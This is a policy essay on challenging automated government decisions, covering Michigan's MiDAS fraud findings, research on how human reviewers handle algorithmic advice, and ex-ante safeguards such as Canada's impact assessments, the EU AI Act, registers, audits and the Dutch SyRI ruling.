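Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in 19 countries to find out what decides such disputes in practice. The cases covered subjects including jobs, housing, credit and government benefits. For each one, Stewart recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded. Success meant a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

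In the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access won one of 11. Good explanations made little difference. In four cases the organisation explained its decision in detail but the challengers obtained no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

Stewart describes a procedural gate, where a challenger needs evidence about the system, and a doctrinal gate, where the law has to recognise her complaint. In Stewart's account, six cases against internet platforms failed at the doctrinal gate because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

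The idea fits the welfare cases well. The Australian job seekers were stuck at the procedural gate because they could not tell that the software had left out a legal step. Danielle Johnson and many Dutch parents had their evidence and faced the doctrinal gate. Johnson won her case, but the parents lost theirs for years.

The percentages are much less reliable. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, so Stewart does not claim that access causes success. Another 17 cases without access were still undecided, and if nine of them succeeded and the rest failed, the rate would rise from 9% to 36%. The paper also gives the number of decided cases without access as 11 in one place and 13 in another.

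A more basic problem is how Stewart, who coded every case alone, classified the borderline ones. A case counted as having partial access if challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how good the argument was, and it is unsurprising that good arguments won more often.

The platform cases are also doubtful examples of full access. Two of them, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, reached the US Supreme Court on motions to dismiss, before the usual exchange of evidence, and the Court did not rest either ruling on Section 230. The two gates are still a useful way to think about where a challenge can fail, but the survey cannot show how many more people would win if a government opened the first one.

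The only success without access came in California, where the unemployment agency locked large numbers of people out of their benefits in 2021 on suspicion of fraud. The agency backed down after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, which, as in the Dutch affair, achieved what individual challenges could not.

### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Many lawyers doubt that machines need special rules. Officials have long had to give reasons for their decisions, and courts have judged whether those reasons were good enough. Caseworkers aren't asked to describe what happened in their brains. Coglianese and Lehr take this view of American law.

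Philosophers have also objected to a right to explanation, and Huang and Grote review their arguments. Some argue that it would require algorithms to be far more open than people expect public policy or even good science to be. Others doubt that ordinary people could use the information, since interpreting it takes statistical training and knowledge of the field. They would prefer independent bodies to test models for safety, much as regulators test medicines.

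The argument is convincing for fixed rules, because existing law can require a notice that gives the rule and the figures, and a claimant can use these to check the result. Australia's job-seeker letters did not meet even this ordinary standard, so better enforcement of the existing duty would have been a large improvement there.

It is weaker for learned models. When a caseworker writes that she doubts an applicant's account of her rent, a tribunal can ask why. Stewart points out that nobody can cross-examine a model in this way. "Your estimated risk was 24%" only restates the result in numbers, without giving a reason for it. But a model can decide the same case again with one fact changed, which no caseworker can do. A right to have this done would put the applicant in roughly the same position as someone who can question an official. Such a right seems to hold models to the same standard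 as caseworkers rather than create a double standard.

Stewart also notes that the existing tools for obtaining evidence mostly become available after formal proceedings begin. Carney could order Australia's welfare department to answer questions about averaging because a recipient had already reached the tribunal. Someone still deciding whether to appeal cannot compel answers, and is likely to give up if the letter contains only a score.

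The critics are right about cost. A city that gives every refused tenant a test version of its model and a case worker might have to cut the grants. If it refuses 5,000 tenants a year and a quarter of them use an hour of a case worker's time at €60, the help costs €75,000, as much as 50 grants of €1,500. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. They object to relying on independent testing instead because the person affected would no longer decide whether to challenge. An independent body could certify that the rent grant model is right for 95% of tenants, but this tenant would still need a way to show that she is among the other 5%.

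## Evidence on who appeals, what human reviewers catch and what people accept

If the rent grant model is right for 95% of tenants, the other 5% depend on their right to challenge it. In an earlier example, only nine of 100 people harmed by a faulty rule got the right result, because some dropped out at each step of a challenge. For any agency, one can write those steps as a formula:

*corrected errors = wrong decisions × share noticed × share appealed × share put right*

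A hypothetical agency that makes a million decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20,000 errors. If half of the people affected notice, a fifth of those appeal, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors that reach them, the agency corrects 1,200 errors, or 6% of the total. These rates are illustrative.

Because the shares multiply, improving only one of them has a limited effect. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections from 1,200 to 2,000. If everybody noticed the errors instead, it would rise to 2,400. Even with both improvements, the agency would leave 16,000 errors uncorrected, because four in five people who notice an error don't appeal.

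The number of wrong decisions and the share that people notice are the least known inputs, because measuring them would mean checking decisions that nobody complained about. Agencies can more easily count appeals and successes, but the success rate can mislead too. Suppose that 1,000 people appeal against correct decisions, in addition to the 2,000 people with real errors, and that 1,200 appeals succeed, all of them against wrong decisions. The published success rate is 40%, although reviewers corrected 60% of the errors they saw.

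The formula covers only errors that appeals correct one at a time, not those an agency corrects for everyone after losing one appeal.

### Who appeals

Few studies measure what share of the people entitled to appeal do so. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes one survey from outside government, in which Sarah Myers West asked 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, so about 48% of those who reported a choice had appealed. Some of the others said they didn't know how to appeal or that they expected no reply.

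That figure is probably too high for platform users in general, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. It is also a poor guide to how benefit claimants behave. A claimant has more at stake than someone who has lost a post, but she may face a deadline, paperwork and the fear of annoying the office that pays her rent. When Australia's employment department told 313 job seekers that it did not intend to compensate them, only about 17% sent in more information.

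AI tools that draft appeals may help people who know they have a case and dread the paperwork, but they can't help people who never saw the decision, like many in Michigan.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency is a useful case because it later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed. In 2013 the agency began processing claims with software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Until 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case.

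The Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's trade union federation, describes the procedure in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*. MiDAS sent questions to claimants' online accounts, often six months or more after they had returned to work and had no reason to log in. If they did not answer, it recorded fraud and added a 400% penalty and 12% interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would have owed $10,000 before interest. Most people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or took money from their wages.

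The federation was campaigning against the governor, but the state's auditor similarly found that in 2014 the agency had failed to inform accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Those who did appeal usually won. Michigan Public (2016) reported the auditor's finding that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't establish the software's overall error rate, which the union federation and OPEN MINDS both put at 92%.

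The later review gives a better estimate. According to SBAM, a small business association in the state, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed and reversed 43,928 of them, or 70%. People who had not appealed were therefore somewhat less likely to be innocent than those who had, but their silence was still poor evidence that the agency's decisions were correct.

The first cases reviewed also gave a misleading picture of the whole. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of the first 22,427 cases it checked, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then moved on to about 28,000 more, where it was reversing only 47.5%, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The later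 cases probably included more in which an investigator had taken part.

Counts of the victims range from 34,000 (Charette, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*) to more than 40,000 (Michigan Public, 2020). The counts may differ because one is of people and the other is of fraud findings. The 62,784 reviewed cases concerned 49,910 people, so if the reversed cases had the same ratio of cases to people, they concerned about 34,900 people.

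It is less clear how many people appealed. If there had been 10,000 appeals, take-up would have been about 14%, and at a success rate of 92% they would have corrected about 17% of the false findings. Correcting half of the false findings at the same success rate would have required roughly 28,900 appeals. The state could hardly have heard that many, since more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were already waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to the audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported.

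Winning an appeal did not always resolve a case either. Blanche Jackson won her appeal against a fraud finding, but the state still said she owed $4,000, Michigan Public reported in 2016. In February 2020, some victims were still waiting for compensation, and two lawsuits had been stuck in the courts for years.

### How Michigan's errors came to light

Appeals produced some of the first evidence of problems with MiDAS. By the spring and early summer of 2014, claimants were showing judges records that pointed to faulty data, according to Government Technology. The agency seems to have lost or corrupted some records when it moved them from a 30-year-old computer into MiDAS. But the judges were deciding individual cases, and MiDAS went on making fraud findings by itself for more than a year.

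As in the Dutch and Australian scandals, people who could compare cases brought about the wider correction. Bridge Michigan reports that Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, exposed the flaws and that a later governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019. The auditor counted appeal results across the state. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called the system "lawless" and warned that Michigan could lose federal money. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that the agency carried out its first review after Levin and other federal officials raised concerns. The state had already changed its policy in 2015 to require employees to review and issue fraud findings.

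Appeal rights deserve part of the credit for exposing the problem, because the auditor's most striking figure came from appeals. Without them, there might have been no sign that most of the findings were false. But appeals were much better at revealing the problem than at correcting it, and the state had to reopen the other cases itself.

### What human oversight policies assume

Michigan responded to these failures in the usual way, by putting employees back in charge of fraud findings. Its own review gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, but only 44% of those in which MiDAS had referred the case to an investigator. Investigators may have prevented many false accusations, although the cases they received may also have been stronger. Even with investigators, the process was still very bad, because 44% of its fraud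 findings were wrong.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise officials' freedom to disagree with the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms well, and that most research suggests people cannot.

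People often accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite error and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

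An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. This is difficult partly because evaluating a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the official can't see how the algorithm reached it.

Green also thinks a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may sometimes change a sentence, and in that case the court still had to decide whether the score was accurate and fair enough.

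Oversight can also shift the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed the officers' poor investigation. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief had chosen to give them the system, which he had previously admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green extends this criticism to review after a decision, arguing that it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about it or can't afford to use it. That seems right, and the evidence from Michigan supports it. He also expects reviewers who judge algorithms badly at first to judge them just as badly on appeal. This is less convincing, because most of his evidence concerns people who see a recommendation before anyone has objected to it. An appeal reviewer hears from someone who has a reason to say the software is wrong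 and may have a payslip to prove it. In Michigan, that was enough for most people who appealed to win.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Reviewers can fail through automation bias, but also through what researchers call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice even when it is good. For the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. A conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, sets out the design:

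1. **Applicants.** The researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay.
2. **Models.** They trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. **Reviewers.** They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between two applicants, twelve times in a row. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

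The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

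The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

These results are compatible, because a model can shift the overall outcome even if reviewers reject much of its advice. In a hypothetical example, reviewers deciding alone choose a woman over a man in 53 of 100 cases. If a biased model changes eight of those decisions, always in the man's favour, they choose the woman 45 times, though they could still truthfully say that they usually made up their own minds.

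Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their figures only partly support this. The professionals' stated preferences did influence their choices, but by about the same amount whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model.

The experiment involved small sums of money, and applicants could not object to the choices, so it is better evidence about routine oversight than about appeals. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they decide at work. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A benefits official who reviews a colleague's decision may feel a similar loyalty, which is a good reason to have an independent tribunal.

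Other experiments suggest that people follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They showed no sign of automation bias, as they followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But in a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful, at least for a time.

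In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They report that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. An experienced officer may therefore reject a faulty recommendation, but also a correct one that contradicts a prejudice.

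In an internal review of a benefit decision, an official may suspect a claimant of fraud and find that the software flagged the same claim. It may be a mistake to treat that agreement as independent confirmation if the software learned from past decisions by officials who had the same suspicion.

In a newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training or experience may have made them less prone to automation bias but did not seem to make them similarly willing to follow good advice.

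These percentages are easy to misread because they seem to cover all trials, including those in which the advice was right. A reviewer might see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If she rejects 16 of the right ones and follows 10 of the wrong ones, her algorithm aversion is 16% and her automation bias is only 10%. But she has missed half of the algorithm's mistakes, which is the figure that matters to someone who received a wrong decision.

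Practice alone may not teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to do so over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Some officials do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a risk tool showed them erroneous scores. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, accepts that the staff were able to override many of the errors. They had the report about the family as well as the score.

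According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a computer, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. This suggests that a tribunal member who must publish reasons is less likely to rely too much on a computer than an official with a daily target.

Having reviewers form a preliminary view before they see the algorithm's suggestion can also help. Green counts this among the more promising ideas. DWP goes further by hiding the Advances model's score from its staff.

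The evidence gives some reason for confidence in appeals that bring something new, such as a document, a witness or a legal argument, but much less in reviews of the same file and score. The last share in the formula therefore varies with the type of error as well as with the reviewer. A tribunal might correct 80% of errors caused by a wrong income figure, because the claimant can show her payslip, but almost none of those caused by a biased model.

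If an agency made 10,000 errors of each type, and in each group half of the people affected noticed and a fifth of those appealed, the tribunal would correct 800 of the wrong income figures and perhaps none of the biased selections. In practice the gap would be wider, since few people would notice the bias. Lyons and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest audits to find discrimination that individual appeals may not reveal.

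### What makes a decision seem fair

According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people judge an authority largely by whether its procedures seem fair. If so, their acceptance of a decision may depend little on how many errors appeals correct, and a right to appeal could make decisions seem more legitimate even to people who never use it or who lose.

Experiments partly support this. In a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and co-authors, participants who compared ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They rated human review with participation as the fairest. In a 2023 experiment on loan applications, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues varied explanations, human oversight and the right to contest separately. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence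 that human oversight had an effect.

These findings don't really conflict. People want a human when they have to choose a reviewer for their own appeal, but they may doubt that human oversight makes much difference when they only read that a system has it. The experiments on oversight suggest this doubt is reasonable.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) warn that a badly designed appeal process may not make decisions seem more legitimate, or may leave people feeling unheard. To find out what people want, they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. A third knew little about AI, a third knew something and a third knew a lot.

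The interviews used a real proposal from Amsterdam for a model that would estimate how likely a reported property was to be an illegal holiday rental. The city had not put it into use. Each participant received an invented first-warning letter that mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet on the system, including a list of what had raised their score, such as "Street code +3.87".

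All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them, which they couldn't learn from the list. One said, "Don't give me these numbers", and asked what rule they had actually broken. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Only those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question things like how the city had developed the model. A detailed technical explanation would therefore mainly help claimants who already know about AI and need the least help.

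Many participants wanted an independent third party who understood both law and data and knew about similar cases. They generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen. They thought individuals could dispute their own cases, but that challenging the system itself would work better if people did it together. One suggested forming a consortium if several neighbours received the same letter.

Participants also felt that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job. They valued the right to contest but thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence after a false accusation. A few wanted compensation for their time, and one wanted city employees to contest the AI's result before sending the letter. On this view, an agency should not rely on citizens to catch its errors, even if it has a good appeals procedure.

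Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these views are, and the participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and were reacting to an imaginary letter. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet unless the interviewer had asked them to, and some became concerned about the system only after reading it. If graduates facing a €21,750 fine might skip the explanation, the share of people who notice an error in an ordinary benefit letter could be well below the half in the opening example.

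### Why acceptance does not prove legitimacy

Even a large rise in perceived legitimacy would not show that an agency has a good claim to be obeyed. In an experiment based on an imaginary case, participants are told that there is a right to appeal, but they cannot know how often appeals succeed or whether the agency corrects the same error for other people. Their ratings would be the same whether appeals corrected 6% of errors or 60%.

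Two hypothetical agencies use the same faulty software. One offers every claimant a friendly phone call with a reviewer who listens carefully but cannot change the result. The other sends curt letters, but checks a sample of its decisions every month and repays everyone it has wronged. Claimants might well find the first agency fairer, even though the second treats them better.

People's perceptions of fairness do count for something, because those affected by a system often know things about it that officials don't, and an authority that nobody accepts cannot work for long. If people who had been through an appeal and knew how the system performed still thought it fair, their judgment would be much better evidence than a reaction to an imaginary case, because it would be based on what they knew.

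Greater trust could even lead people to notice fewer errors. One participant in the Delft interviews assumed the data was of good quality because the system belonged to a public body. People who think this way have less reason to check a decision. If trust lowered the share who notice an error from 50% to 40%, the agency in the opening example would correct 960 errors instead of 1,200. It would also receive fewer appeals, which its managers could easily mistake for an improvement.

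## Checks that do not wait for a complaint

Few appeals may only mean that claimants are not noticing mistakes, so governments also use checks that start without a complaint. Some happen before a system goes live and others while it runs, and courts can sometimes hear one case on behalf of everyone affected. The table compares these checks with the five conditions under which a right to challenge could make automated decisions legitimate.

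| Control | Conditions it helps to meet | What it can't do for one person |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that authorises the automation | The rule has authority | Show whether her own result is right |
| Testing against the law before launch | The rule has authority | Catch a wrong figure in her file |
| Impact assessment | Somebody learns of the error, ideally before launch | Reopen her case |
| Public register | People learn that the system exists | Tell her whether the agency used it on her |
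| Standing audit | Somebody finds the error, and a correction can reach everyone | Guarantee that anybody opens her file |
| Court action for a group | A court tests the rule's authority, and its ruling can reach everyone | Give her a quick answer |

None of these controls gives her a usable way to appeal.

### A law that authorises the software

Germany has one of the clearest statutes of this kind. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let agencies fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Under such a rule, Australia's employment department would have had to stop cancelling job seekers' benefits automatically in April 2022, when the word "may" in the law gave officials a choice about whether to cancel them.

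A vaguer authorisation is a much weaker check. Throughout Robodebt, Australian social security law let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. This allowed a computer to do only what an official could lawfully do, and no official could lawfully create a debt from averaged income. Permission to automate is useful only if the law also specifies what the software must take into account.

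Even the German rule has a large gap because it covers only fully automated decisions. It doesn't apply to a model that picks people for checks if an official makes the decision afterwards.

### Testing before launch in Canada

Canada's rules reach further. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people, and to those that only help an official make them. It covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so both Robodebt's formula and a fraud score would fall under it. An agency has to take these steps:

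1. **Score the system.** The agency completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels.
2. **Consult and test.** It consults its lawyers from the concept stage and tests the data and the model for unintended bias.
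3. **Get a peer review.** From level 2 upwards, qualified experts review the system. The agency must publish the review or a summary before launch, as Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.
4. **Keep a human in charge.** At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision.
5. **Keep checking.** After launch, the agency monitors results and updates the assessment on a schedule.

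The level matters a great deal, and the agency itself answers the questions that determine it. Under the published scoring rules, a system with 51% to 75% of the possible risk points belongs in level 3. If the agency earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system at 54% would drop to about 46%, which is level 2, and could then decide without a human. The deduction is reasonable if the promised safeguards work. The officials who run the assessment call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

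Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that agencies had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself, and that the defence department had failed to do one. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that a 2021 draft of an internal review found the directive too narrow. Among other gaps, the directive gave too little guidance on what should happen to earlier recommendations once somebody discovers that a system gives bad advice, although people who received decisions based on those recommendations would need such guidance.

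Agencies have since published more, including the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts a backlog of Employment Insurance recalculations so that officers can start with the cases that matter most. The model looks for cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If it wrongly puts a claimant's case in that group, she may stay underpaid and have no new decision to appeal. Officers could find such errors by recalculating a random sample of the group.

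A test is reliable only if testers compare the results with the right answers. In the earlier Robodebt example, averaging gave a woman who owed nothing a debt of A$5,525. A tester who worked from the statute would expect zero and report an error, but one who used the department's instructions, which prescribed averaging, would expect A$5,525 and pass the software. Australia's employment department tested its job-seeker system this way, against its own instructions.

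Tests can also miss problems if they are done at the wrong time. The job-seeker software had not been modified when a change in the law made it unlawful, so a duty to retest modified software would not have helped. Canada's scheduled reviews might have caught the problem.

But a test only produces information, which officials can disregard. Government lawyers told Australian officials in 2014 that the law required them to use actual fortnightly income, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Canada's directive is an internal government policy, and the Treasury Board decides the penalties for ignoring it. The directive requires agencies to tell people about existing routes of appeal but does not create new ones.

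### The European impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU has postponed this duty, which will now apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

The city with the rent grant model would have to describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups it will affect and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the model and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It would then notify a national supervisor and enter a summary in an EU database. The supervisor doesn't have to approve the assessment before the city starts using the model.

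If the Dutch tax authority had faced this duty in 2013, its officials would have had to consider in writing what the childcare model might do to parents without Dutch nationality. A lawyer or a member of parliament who read the summary might have objected years before the Data Protection Authority did. But the officials could have written that a human checked every selected file, which was true but did not protect the parents. The all-or-nothing rule, which made the debts so large, was not part of the AI system, so the assessment would not have covered it unless officials chose to mention it.

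A tenant who thinks the city's assessment was careless can complain to the supervisor. But the Act does not invalidate the city's decision to refuse her, so she still has to challenge it in the ordinary way.

### What registers leave out

Registers depend on agencies to report their own systems. In the Netherlands, where the law still does not require registration, the tax authority had registered fewer than half of its impactful algorithms. Britain announced in early 2024 that publication would become mandatory for central government. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no ministry had registered an AI system since the announcement, though the register grew quickly afterwards.

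Missing entries do more harm than their number suggests, because a reader can't tell an agency that has no systems from one that hasn't reported them. Canada's new federal register has the same weakness. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 of its entries and found that they came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The researchers conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability".

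Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions of the systems, not the systems themselves, so their findings can't show how well staff use the software. According to the OECD, the register is an early version that the government assembled from existing sources to gather feedback. Some of its gaps may therefore close. The study found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but a tool that only staff use can still determine whose case they open.

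Registers are most useful to people who already know what to look for, and a claimant without a lawyer will probably never read one. Outsiders can see that DWP is inconsistent about whether its Advances model involves automated decisions, because DWP had to publish a record. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an immigration lawyer in Canada uses the published impact assessments to understand how software influences decisions about his clients.

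In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed to put such checks into law. His bill from the 2024–26 session would have made public authorities complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*). According to Computer Weekly, the government replied that its own measures, including what became the Data (Use and Access) Act, were sufficient. But the safeguards in that Act mostly help people after a decision, if they know about it and respond, so they are not a substitute for an assessment before launch.

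### What a standing audit can find

An auditor can choose what to examine without waiting for a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms public bodies were using and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The Court can publish such findings and press ministers for a response, but it can't order an agency to change a decision or repay anyone.

How much an audit finds depends on how common the error is. If an error affects a share *p* of decisions and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one case is

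*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and the auditor checks 1,000 of them carefully. An error that affects one decision in 500, or 2,000 people, has about an 86% chance of turning up. One that affects one in 10,000, or 100 people, has less than a 10% chance. Audits are therefore good at finding widespread errors, which claimants struggle to prove, and poor at finding rare ones, which may be obvious to the person concerned. Checking more files would help with rare errors, and AI may make that cheaper.

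### SyRI: a group challenge to a whole system

In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down an entire risk-scoring scheme in a case that did not depend on anyone having lost a benefit. The scheme was called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system). A law in force since 2014 let municipalities, benefits offices, the tax authority and other public bodies pool 17 categories of data about residents, such as work, fines, debts, housing and health insurance. Software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods and did not individually notify the people it flagged.

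Civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets such organisations sue to protect other people's interests. The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch judges may not test acts of parliament against the constitution, but can set aside those that conflict with a human rights treaty.

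The state had refused to reveal the risk model and its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour. Challengers usually lose when a model is kept secret, because they can't prove that it is wrong. In this case the secrecy counted against the state, because the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They concluded that the law did not contain enough safeguards to justify such an intrusion. The government did not appeal.

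The ruling is a problem for the weak form of the sufficiency claim, which relies on a valid law and a right to challenge. Parliament had passed the SyRI law, and the people it affected could still object to any benefit decision that followed an investigation. But the court found that the law lacked safeguards against what happened to them before any decision.

Group actions have limits too. The judgment came six years after the law took effect. By then, according to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud. The ruling did not compensate residents whom the software had already flagged. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved another law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

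The judgment also did not directly affect the childcare benefit model, which was doing more harm. Campaigners could challenge the published text of the SyRI law, but the tax authority had introduced the childcare model without a statute of its own, and few outsiders knew how it worked. Requiring a law for each such system might therefore help even if parliament approves the laws without much thought, because it makes the systems visible to people who can sue. The Robodebt class actions, by contrast, mainly recovered money after the harm was done.

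### Australia's unfinished framework

In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission made the two recommendations that the Ombudsman later cited in the aged care case. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework covering review, plain-language explanations and expert access to the rules. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and usability.

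The government accepted both recommendations that November, in the response published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This was a limited commitment, because both begin with a request only to "consider" something. In the same response, the government said that individuals would gain a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that it was "considering this proposal" and still developing the framework.

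Ministers announced the framework again on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* assigns the work to the Attorney-General but gives no timetable. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* overlooked this announcement when it later stated that there was no government commitment to introduce safeguards, but it was correct that agencies still had no such law to follow.

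A smaller reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. A claimant could learn from the policy that an agency automates some decisions, but not whether it automated the decision in her case.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September, as Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) records. These are its main provisions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026):

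- Agencies may not automate unlawfully, and generally may not automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.
- They must assess the risks before they automate.
- They must notify people affected by an automated decision and give them a meaningful explanation.
- For high-risk uses, a human must be able to override the system.
- Existing routes of review remain open.
- The government must keep a public register of systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman gains powers to review and audit them.

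The ban on automating discretion would have applied to the job-seeker cancellations, and the override rule targets cases like the aged care tool. A ban on unlawful automation would have added little in the case of Robodebt, because averaging was already unlawful. An Ombudsman with a duty to investigate and a right to see the rules might have made more difference, though officials deceived the Ombudsman who investigated in 2017.

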